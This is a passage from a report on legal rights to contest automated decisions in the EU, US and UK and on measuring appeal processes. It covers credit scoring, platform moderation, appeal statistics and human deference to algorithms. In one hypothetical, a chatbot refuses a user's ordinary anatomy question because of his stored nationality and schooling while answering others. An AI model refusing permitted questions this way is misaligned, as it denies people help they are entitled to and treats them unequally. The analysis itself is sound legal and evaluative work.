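| EU: Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | An online platform restricts a user's content or account | A free complaint process and access to an outside dispute body | National regulators and, for the largest platforms, the European Commission |
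| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | The specific reasons | Federal agencies and courts |
| California: automated decision regulations | Technology replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Notice, an explanation and often an opt-out or a human appeal | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision involves no meaningful human input | Information, human review and a chance to contest the decision | The data protection regulator |

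Article 86 and the American credit law entitle people to an explanation, but neither makes anyone reconsider the decision.

### Fully automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids organizations from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15 also gives people the right to see their own data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

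These rules used to be hard to apply to credit scoring. A lender often buys a score from an agency, which could say that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision, while the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in its 2023 ruling on the German agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Freiesleben and colleagues describe this reading of "decision" as broad.

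The ruling also helps people whom many lenders reject because of the same score. They can complain to the agency, and a corrected score could change the result at all of those lenders. But Article 22 does not apply if an employee really weighs the application and doesn't rely heavily on a score.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because her credit was too poor according to an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency that made the assessment to explain its logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

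CK still got no explanation. The city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had given her nothing new since losing the case. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

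CK then asked a Vienna court to have the judgment enforced. An expert appointed by the court listed what the agency had to disclose to her, which included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same method in the year around her own score.

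The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them, including which of their data the system used. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because most people could not understand either. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The agency also had to explain why its account of CK's credit differed from the result it gave the phone company.

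The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which often can't show that a decision was wrong. It therefore fits poorly with the Court's own view that the main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision effectively. The Court said only that a national court "could" find such an explanation sufficient, so judges remain free to require more.

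### How much evidence the GDPR already grants

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably entitles people to all the evidence they need to contest a decision. Nadia is an invented borrower whose lender rejected her because it estimated her chance of repaying at 65%. She would need several kinds of evidence to contest this, and the legal case for a right to some kinds is much stronger than for others.

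| What Nadia wants | Legal basis proposed | How well it fits the 2025 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Her file, so she can find the debt she has already repaid | Duty to correct inaccurate personal data | Well: the Court confirmed that people must be able to check their data |
| To submit ten years of rent records | Right to express her point of view | Fairly well, though the lender may still reject her |
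| To rerun the model with different inputs | Right to an explanation, read broadly | Uncertain: the lender might only have to describe the effect of changes |
| To know how many equally good models would approve her | Right to an explanation, and a duty to minimize errors | Poorly: the lender never applied those models to her |

The last row is the hardest to defend. The Court spoke of the procedure "actually applied", and a model the lender never built is not part of that procedure. Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on the GDPR's preamble, under which organizations should use appropriate statistical methods and reduce the risk of errors. A regulator could reasonably read this as a reason for lenders to test how arbitrary their models are, but it is a bigger step to say that each applicant has a right to the results.

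More practically, they argue that companies shouldn't be able to meet their duties with standard technical explanations alone, although the Court appears to allow this. A national judge could reconcile the two positions by accepting a counterfactual as the explanation while also requiring the lender to open the file and consider new evidence.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Insurance Europe (2026), which represents insurers, says the proposal clarifies when companies may automate decisions and removes none of the safeguards. It also says inconsistent interpretations of the current text have left consumers and companies uncertain.

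### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, anyone affected by a decision can ask the organization using the AI system to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. The European Commission publishes the text on its AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*.

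The system must fall under one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

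Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that it therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That is true of fully automated decisions, but many lenders and employers keep a person in the process, and for their applicants Article 86 could be the only right to an explanation. BEUC, a consumer organization that campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions, but Article 86 provides no procedure for doing so.

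It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Austrian social affairs ministry's consumer guide, *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave the right's start date as August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act, postponing the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86. It also left the general start date unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms.

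On the text alone, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. A lender could object that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The wording favors the applicant, but the amendment doesn't settle the question.

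Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the main rules start, the amended Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could let a bank keep using an old credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The exemption also applies to new copies of an old, unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

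### Platforms and their users

The Digital Services Act comes closest to a full appeal process, but only for moderation decisions. If an online platform, such as a social network, removes a user's post or suspends their account for breaking the law or the platform's terms, Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

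A misclassified post is therefore easier to contest, at least formally, than many refusals of work or credit. This is probably because platforms make far more moderation decisions than courts could ever handle.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the regulation that implements the Act, "you failed to reach a qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant obtain a copy and dispute errors in it.

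In November 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator proposed that the same regulation no longer allow claims that a neutral-looking lending policy hurts one group more than another. The proposal did not concern the duty to give reasons, but that duty and these claims are connected in practice, because applicants who learn only the reasons for the decision in their own case will rarely discover such a policy.

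Stewart treats the credit laws as a precedent for stronger rights, but thinks they require too little. An applicant told that she has "insufficient credit history" understands the reason but can't tell whether the lender assessed her history correctly or treated similar applicants the same way.

California's regulations, adopted in September 2025, go further. They cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses already using automated decision-making technology for these decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using it, explain the decision on request and often let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. The state privacy law behind the regulations exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal law, so the regulations may not cover a refused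 loan.

State rules can be unstable. For example, Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, would have given people who were refused a job or a loan the reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before those duties began, so the original text may not reflect what people in Colorado can demand.

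The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most fully automated decisions no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions, but the organization must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A rejected borrower has much the same safeguards as in the EU, while lenders have more freedom to automate their decisions.

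### Who pays, and what happens to trade secrets

The practical objection to these rights is that they cost money and expose valuable methods. Freiesleben and colleagues concede much of this. To show an applicant how other models would have decided, a lender would have to build those models, and each would have to meet the same fairness standards as the lender's own. A company would also need staff to read any extra evidence applicants sent, and letting people query a model could reveal how it works.

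EU legislators have accepted part of this argument. The preamble to the 2026 amendment states that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards were late. The legislators postponed the high-risk rules rather than dropping them.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because a country can't decide the result of that weighing in advance.

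This division of labor is sensible, since a company shouldn't judge its own secrecy claim, but it is slow. A court ruled in CK's favor in 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling more than five years later, over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would persist that long, and a company that expects them to give up has little reason to explain itself early.

Freiesleben and colleagues answer the cost objection by arguing that if a company can't support people in contesting a decision, it may be questionable to automate that decision at all. This is persuasive for mortgages but less so for a cheap phone contract, where a full investigation could cost more than the company stands to earn and offering a prepaid plan might serve the customer better. Stewart adds that companies also benefit, because outside challenges reveal defects they would otherwise miss.

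American courts have sometimes allowed the use of software whose workings are secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that he could not check the COMPAS risk score used in his sentencing. According to Stewart, Wisconsin's supreme court acknowledged that the software's opacity was a problem but upheld its use.

### A refused loan and a refused question

Suppose Nadia's lender rejected her application using only software. Suppose also that Tomas asks a chatbot an ordinary question about anatomy. The chatbot has stored that he is a foreigner who left school at 14, and it refuses to answer, although it answers the same question for other users.

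| Law | Nadia's loan | Tomas's question |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Her data, an explanation and human review | His stored data and the correction of any errors |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Little extra, unless an employee made the decision with the software's help | Nothing |
| Digital Services Act | Nothing, because a lender is not an online platform | Nothing, because the chatbot removed nothing he had posted |
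| US credit law | Specific reasons | Nothing |
| California's regulations | Possibly nothing, because of the exemption for financial data | Nothing |
| UK law | Her data, information about the decision and human review | His stored data and the correction of any errors |

Tomas has a weak claim because one unanswered question rarely has legal or similarly significant effects. Chatbots are not exempt, however. If a public agency made a chatbot the only way to apply for a benefit, and the chatbot refused to take his application, he would have a much stronger claim that the refusal was a significant decision about him.

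Tomas's right to see stored data is still useful. The Court of Justice treats information that a company generates about a person as personal data, so the right should cover guesses about his education or nationality as well as what he typed. An adult whom a service has wrongly labeled a child could also use this right. But correcting a profile helps only if the profile is wrong. Tomas did leave school at 14, and none of these laws entitles him to a review of how the chatbot used that fact.

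Discrimination law might cover a chatbot that refuses one nationality more often, but Tomas would have to discover the pattern and prove it. Regulators are better placed to do that because a single person sees only their own result. Stewart describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examined results across many applicants and found that the tutoring company iTutorGroup's software filtered out older ones, which led to a $365,000 settlement in 2023.

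Access to evidence isn't enough if the law doesn't allow the claim. Stewart's collection of legal cases includes a few examples, six cases against online platforms in which the claimants had full access to evidence about the algorithm. They lost all six because of Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

These rights apply even less to stereotyped output. When a model gives Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often, it has made no decision about anybody, so there is nothing to explain or reverse. Passers-by whose faces police scan also have no individual decision to contest if police then delete the scans. Someone whom police wrongly arrest after a match can sue, as in the Kentucky case, but police may scan thousands of other people to make that one arrest.

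Borrowers with fixed predictions receive explanations, but these may not help them. A lender can lawfully give a reason the applicant cannot change, such as a default many years ago. If the record is accurate, the applicant can obtain every document the law provides and still have no way to get the loan.

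## Designing and testing an appeal process

Even where people have a legal right to human review, how much it helps them depends on how the organization runs the review. An appeal has seven stages, and a failure at any of them can leave someone with a wrong decision or a loss that hasn't been put right.

| Stage | Design choice | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How and when to tell people about a decision | They never learn of the decision or of their right to appeal |
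| Reasons | How specific to be, and whether to say that software decided | The reasons are too vague to answer, or nobody reads them |
| Filing | How much to ask of people, in which languages and by what deadline | People with good cases give up |
| Independent review | Who reviews, what they see and how long they have | Reviewers defer to the machine |
| Correction | Whether the result is binding and who carries it out | The person wins and nothing changes |
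| Repair of the loss | What the person gets back for the time in between | The decision changes, but lost money or work does not return |
| Fix to the system | Who looks for patterns in the reversals | The system repeats the mistake on people who don't appeal |

People do not always take in the reasons they are sent. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) built an appeal form for people banned from r/pics, a picture-sharing forum on Reddit. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why moderators had banned them, although the ban message gave the reason. The researchers then changed the first question so that people had to copy out the reason.

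The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) recommended that platforms tell users whether software or a person made a decision, since this may affect whether they appeal. It also recommended that people be able to complete an appeal without a lawyer. Some organizations may prefer a difficult process. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* accuses platforms of designing burdensome forms to discourage people from reporting illegal content, and a company could discourage appeals the same way.

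Harm is easier to repair if the organization limits the loss while an appeal is pending. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that people banned from the company's Claude chatbot for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data. A public agency could similarly keep paying a benefit until it decides the appeal. The Dutch tax authority instead stopped families' childcare benefit while it investigated them.

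### When one group appeals less

Suppose a public agency takes benefit applications through a chatbot. The chatbot refuses 10,000 applications from each of two groups, and 500 of the refusals in each group are wrong. For now, assume that only wrongly refused people appeal.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
| Refusals reversed | 160 | 40 |
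| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrongful refusals left in place | 340 | 460 |

The chatbot is equally accurate for both groups, and reviewers treat their appeals equally well, but group A gets four times as many wrong refusals overturned. After appeals, 3.4% of the original refusals in group A are still wrong, compared with 4.6% in group B. The appeal process has therefore created a gap in the final decisions that was not in the chatbot's decisions.

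Appeals reverse 32% of group A's wrongful refusals and 8% of group B's. Each share is the group's appeal rate multiplied by its reversal rate. Better reviewers would barely help group B, since even perfect ones would reverse only 50 of its wrongful refusals. If its members appealed as often as group A's, appeals would reverse 160. The agency could also look for a common cause in the 200 refusals it has reversed and then reopen the other 800 itself, which would help group B most.

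Real appeal rates can differ this much for reasons unrelated to the strength of people's cases. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined an algorithm that values homes for property tax, and found that both appeals and the reductions they win rise steeply with a home's value. However, appeals did not materially undo the improvement from a reform that had made the algorithm's valuations fairer between cheap and expensive homes. An appeal process can therefore be unequal without doing much damage overall, so evaluators need to measure final outcomes as well as who appeals.

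### A five-minute form

Making an appeal harder to file saves reviewers' time, but it may also deter people who deserve to win. Atreja and colleagues tested this on r/pics from April to August 2022 by randomly assigning 880 banned users to one of two processes. Users in the ordinary process only had to message the moderators, while the others had to complete a form about their behavior and the forum's rules before moderators saw their appeal.

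| | Ordinary process | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals started | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Share granted, of appeals started | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Share granted, of appeals seen | 11.0% | 32.1% |

The form took a median of just under five minutes, yet 70% of the people asked to complete it gave up. The rate was 91% among people whose first message was abusive and 67% among the rest. People whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish. Moderators replied to 80% of the appeals they saw when the form was used, compared with 60% under the ordinary process.

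The form seems to have discouraged mainly weak appeals, because the number granted fell only slightly and the difference was not statistically significant. But so few appeals succeeded that the results are also compatible with the form cutting the success rate by up to about half. The researchers collected no demographic data and note that the English-language form may have been harder for people with another first language, so the 311 people who gave up could have come disproportionately from some groups.

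When moderators on r/pics granted an appeal, they were also not always admitting an error. One moderator explained that it was enough for a user to know the guidelines and be willing to follow them. Someone wrongly refused a benefit should not have to show that they will behave better in future.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The form changed who appealed. The overturn rate on the appeals that moderators saw was nearly three times as high with the form as without it, although random assignment makes it unlikely that the bans were any less justified.

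The same thing can happen in the benefits example. In group A, 5% of the refusals are wrong, and reviewers overturn 160 of the 200 that are appealed, or 80%. If another 1,400 people appeal correct refusals and lose, the overturn rate will fall to 10% (160 of 1,600), even though the chatbot is wrong just as often.

The number of reversals is a lower bound on the number of errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) derives this bound for platforms that remove users' posts. Let *D* be the number of decisions, *F* the number that were wrong and *R* the number reversed on appeal.

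1. Each reversal concerns a different one of the *D* decisions.
2. A reviewer reversed it because it was wrong by the organization's own standard, on the original evidence.
3. The reversed decisions are therefore all among the wrong ones, so *R* ≤ *F*.
4. Dividing by *D* gives *R*/*D* ≤ *F*/*D*, so the error rate is at least *R*/*D*.

The bound holds even if the people who appeal aren't typical. If few people appeal, *R* is small and the bound is still correct, but far below the true error rate.

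Some reversals may be mistakes or gestures of goodwill rather than admissions of error. If these make up a share ε of reversals, the bound becomes *F* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*. In Agarwal and colleagues' invented example, a platform aims to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong. It makes one million removals and reverses 47,000, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of those reversals were not genuine, because only then could it have made 30,000 or fewer errors. The first 30,001 genuine reversals are enough to show that the platform missed its target, even if more appeals are still to come.

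The bound depends on counting reversals correctly. If a December decision is reversed in January, the reversal must count against December's decisions. A reversal based on new evidence, such as Nadia's rent records, doesn't count, because the original decision may have been right on the evidence available. Reviewers who make the same error about a rule as the software will uphold its mistakes, which makes the bound too low.

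A low bound does not show that decisions are good, and comparing bounds between groups can be badly misleading. In the benefits example, the bound is 1.6% for group A and 0.4% for group B, although the true figure is 5% for both. If the agency's target were 1%, the reversals would reveal a failure for group A but not for group B. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives less protection to groups who appeal less, and that it cannot test for discrimination.

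An organization can also make its record look better by granting fewer appeals. EU rules require platforms to publish indicators of accuracy, but not to declare a target in advance that reversals could show they missed. The rules also don't define accuracy, so a platform that defines it as the share of decisions not overturned will appear more accurate when it rejects more appeals.

A platform might instead compare its reversals with an audit, in which experts check a random sample of decisions. Agarwal and colleagues show that this comparison tests the audit rather than the platform's decisions. Suppose an audit concludes that at most 20,000 removals were wrong, but the platform has already reversed 47,000. Then the audit or the appeal records must be faulty. But if the platform's decisions got much worse and the audit measured this correctly, the two figures would agree, and the comparison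 would not reveal the decline.

All three researchers work at Meta, which runs such platforms, and they have not tested the method on real records. The proof is simple enough for readers to check without trusting the researchers or seeing such a test.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

People often trust software too much, so human reviewers may miss the errors they are meant to catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and checked less when they had automation. It also warns that human review turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases.

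People vary in how often they defer to AI advice. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification themselves, then received advice from an AI system. Members of the public switched from their own answer to wrong advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US military academy 3.9%. Whatever made the cadets more resistant to wrong advice did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. These switching rates may understate deference in appeals, where reviewers usually see the machine's decision before forming a view.

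Whether reviewers step in when the software is wrong matters more than how often they defer to it on average. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which are the ones an appeal reviewer most needs to correct.

Research on courts is more mixed. According to *Man and machine* (2026), several studies found that people often override algorithmic recommendations, and one found that some judges do better than the algorithm. But overriding is not always an improvement. Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's race predicted when judges departed from a sentencing algorithm's advice, with Black defendants getting longer sentences. *Man and machine* also describes an assessment of the evidence that rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias.

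In a well-known experiment, Green and Chen (2019) asked people to judge defendants with and without an algorithm's risk score. Accounts of the results differ. *Man and machine* reports that the score made people's predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports no improvement in accuracy. Both describe unequal effects by race.

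An organization could ask reviewers to record their own decisions before they see the machine's, and give them enough time to investigate. A second layer of checking may add little. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

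### A language model as the second reviewer

If people defer to software or lack the time to review properly, a different AI system could review the decision instead. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) tested this on sellers' appeals against an online marketplace's restrictions. In each case, a human reviewer had rejected the appeal and a second, more expert reviewer had then checked the rejection. The researchers asked a language model to predict the second reviewer's decision.

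The model agreed with the second reviewer 70.8% of the time when it was given only the case. Agreement rose to 95.8% with a fuller system that retrieved similar past cases, listed the checks that had settled them, and requested more information if the file lacked the evidence for an essential check.

The test set had only 27 cases, which can't produce a score of 95.8%. That score matches 23 out of 24, so the researchers may have left out three cases. The live test is somewhat better evidence. Over four weeks, the system agreed with the second reviewer in 132 of 136 cases, and it never reinstated a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked.

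"Accuracy" here means agreement with a person who may also be wrong. A system trained to imitate reviewers who wrongly reject one group's appeals would score well by rejecting them too. Du and colleagues did not report results by group, and 136 cases would reveal only very large differences between groups.

Second reviewers often overturned decisions because they had checked more, for instance by confirming an invoice with a supplier, not because they had reasoned better from the same file. In the 27 test cases, overturned rejections involved an average of 4.9 checks, compared with 2.0 for the others. If an appeal gives a new reviewer the same file and no way to investigate, the reviewer will probably miss many of the same mistakes.

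Investigating an appeal takes time. One seller accused of selling expired food went through three stages over 107 days before winning a final decision. The evidence included 4,523 other transactions with no such problem. Final approval does not restore any sales lost while waiting.

### Millions of appeals under the Digital Services Act

The largest published record of appeals comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users complain to a platform and then take the dispute to an outside body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for both routes. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the cases of one such outside body.

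| Who decided | Source and period | Decisions | Went against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform itself | European Commission, first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| The platform itself | Maynard, July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Outside bodies | European Commission, January to June 2025 | over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Outside bodies | Maynard, July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
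| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |

The 30% and 88% reversal rates mostly cover decisions that someone thought worth disputing, so they can't be read as error rates for all platform decisions. Reversal rates also vary widely between services. Maynard finds that YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of the complaints it ruled on, and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5%. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms gave users for making clearly unfounded complaints. Such suspensions may stop abuse of the system, but they could also deter people with good cases.

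In 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the body ruled for the user by default. Counting these default rulings raises its overturn rate from 59% to 88%. These default rulings may also help explain the 85.5% in Maynard's data, which Maynard suggests could reflect stronger cases or overly lenient self-review by platforms. The body's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives its newest figures, which cover October 2025 to September 2026. In that period, the body received 43,000 disputes and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions for which it could review the content.

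Winning by default often achieves little, because the outside bodies' rulings don't bind the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but by the end of March 2026 it had seen enough content to review fewer than 150 of them. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that people who complained to another body, User Rights, ended up with what they wanted 69% of the time for TikTok and under 7% of the time for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but the difference between two companies facing the same body is hard to dismiss.

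Outside review is also rare and slow. Platforms decided roughly 3,000 internal complaints for each dispute users took to an outside body, and Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a case. Cost is probably not the main barrier. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) note that all eleven certified bodies are currently free for users and that platforms pay whether they win or lose. They argue that this arrangement rewards the bodies for handling more cases rather than handling them well.

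### What AI companies publish

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the outcomes of appeals. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest figures, and its *Platform Security* (2025) gives those for 2024. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes the company's appeal figures for late 2025.

| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
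|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturn rate | 4.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The overturn rate roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, while the share of bans that people appealed hardly changed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or received fewer hopeless appeals, but these totals do not show which.

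The bottom row is only a rough minimum for the share of bans that were wrong, because some bans overturned in one period may date from the period before. The true share could be much higher, since more than 96% of bans drew no appeal. It could also be close to the minimum if, for instance, most of the banned accounts were spam accounts whose owners saw no point in appealing. Having experts review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed would help estimate the true share.

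On its help page, Anthropic asks people to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and promises to reply as soon as possible without giving a deadline. The published totals don't show how long appeals take or which groups file them. They also cover banned accounts, not refused messages, so they can't be used to estimate how often Claude wrongly refuses a question.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the same six months on other subjects, such as government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material.

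### Six measures for an evaluator

An evaluator who wants to know whether an appeal process works equally well for different groups could report these measures separately for each group:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Notice | Ask a sample of affected people whether they knew about the decision, the reason and the right to appeal |
| Appeal rate | Have experts check a random sample of decisions, then find what share of the wrong ones people appealed |
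| Reversal of planted errors | Add cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue and count how many they reverse |
| Time | Count the days from the original decision until the correction takes effect, including the slowest cases |
| Cost to the person | Record fees, hours and documents needed, including for people who gave up |
| Loss repaired | Compare what successful appellants lost with what they got back |

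The ordinary appeal rate, which divides appeals by all decisions, can mislead because a group that appeals less might have received fewer wrong decisions. Checking a random sample of decisions for errors first, and then looking at who appealed, shows whether people with good cases are not appealing.

Planted errors avoid the main weakness of an overturn rate because the evaluator knows the right answer in advance. The planted cases should be invented or copied from closed cases, so that nobody is harmed by a deliberate mistake. They should also include correct decisions, since a reviewer who reverses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. With 100 planted errors per group and a true reversal rate of 80%, each group's measured rate would usually fall within about eight percentage points of the true rate, so a five-point gap between groups could easily be due to chance.

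Reporting by group requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and people may not want to share that with an organization that has just turned them down. An outside evaluator could collect this information in a voluntary survey and give the organization only the totals. People who ignored the original notice may also ignore the survey, so the evaluator should try to reach them another way, such as by phone or through a local advice center.
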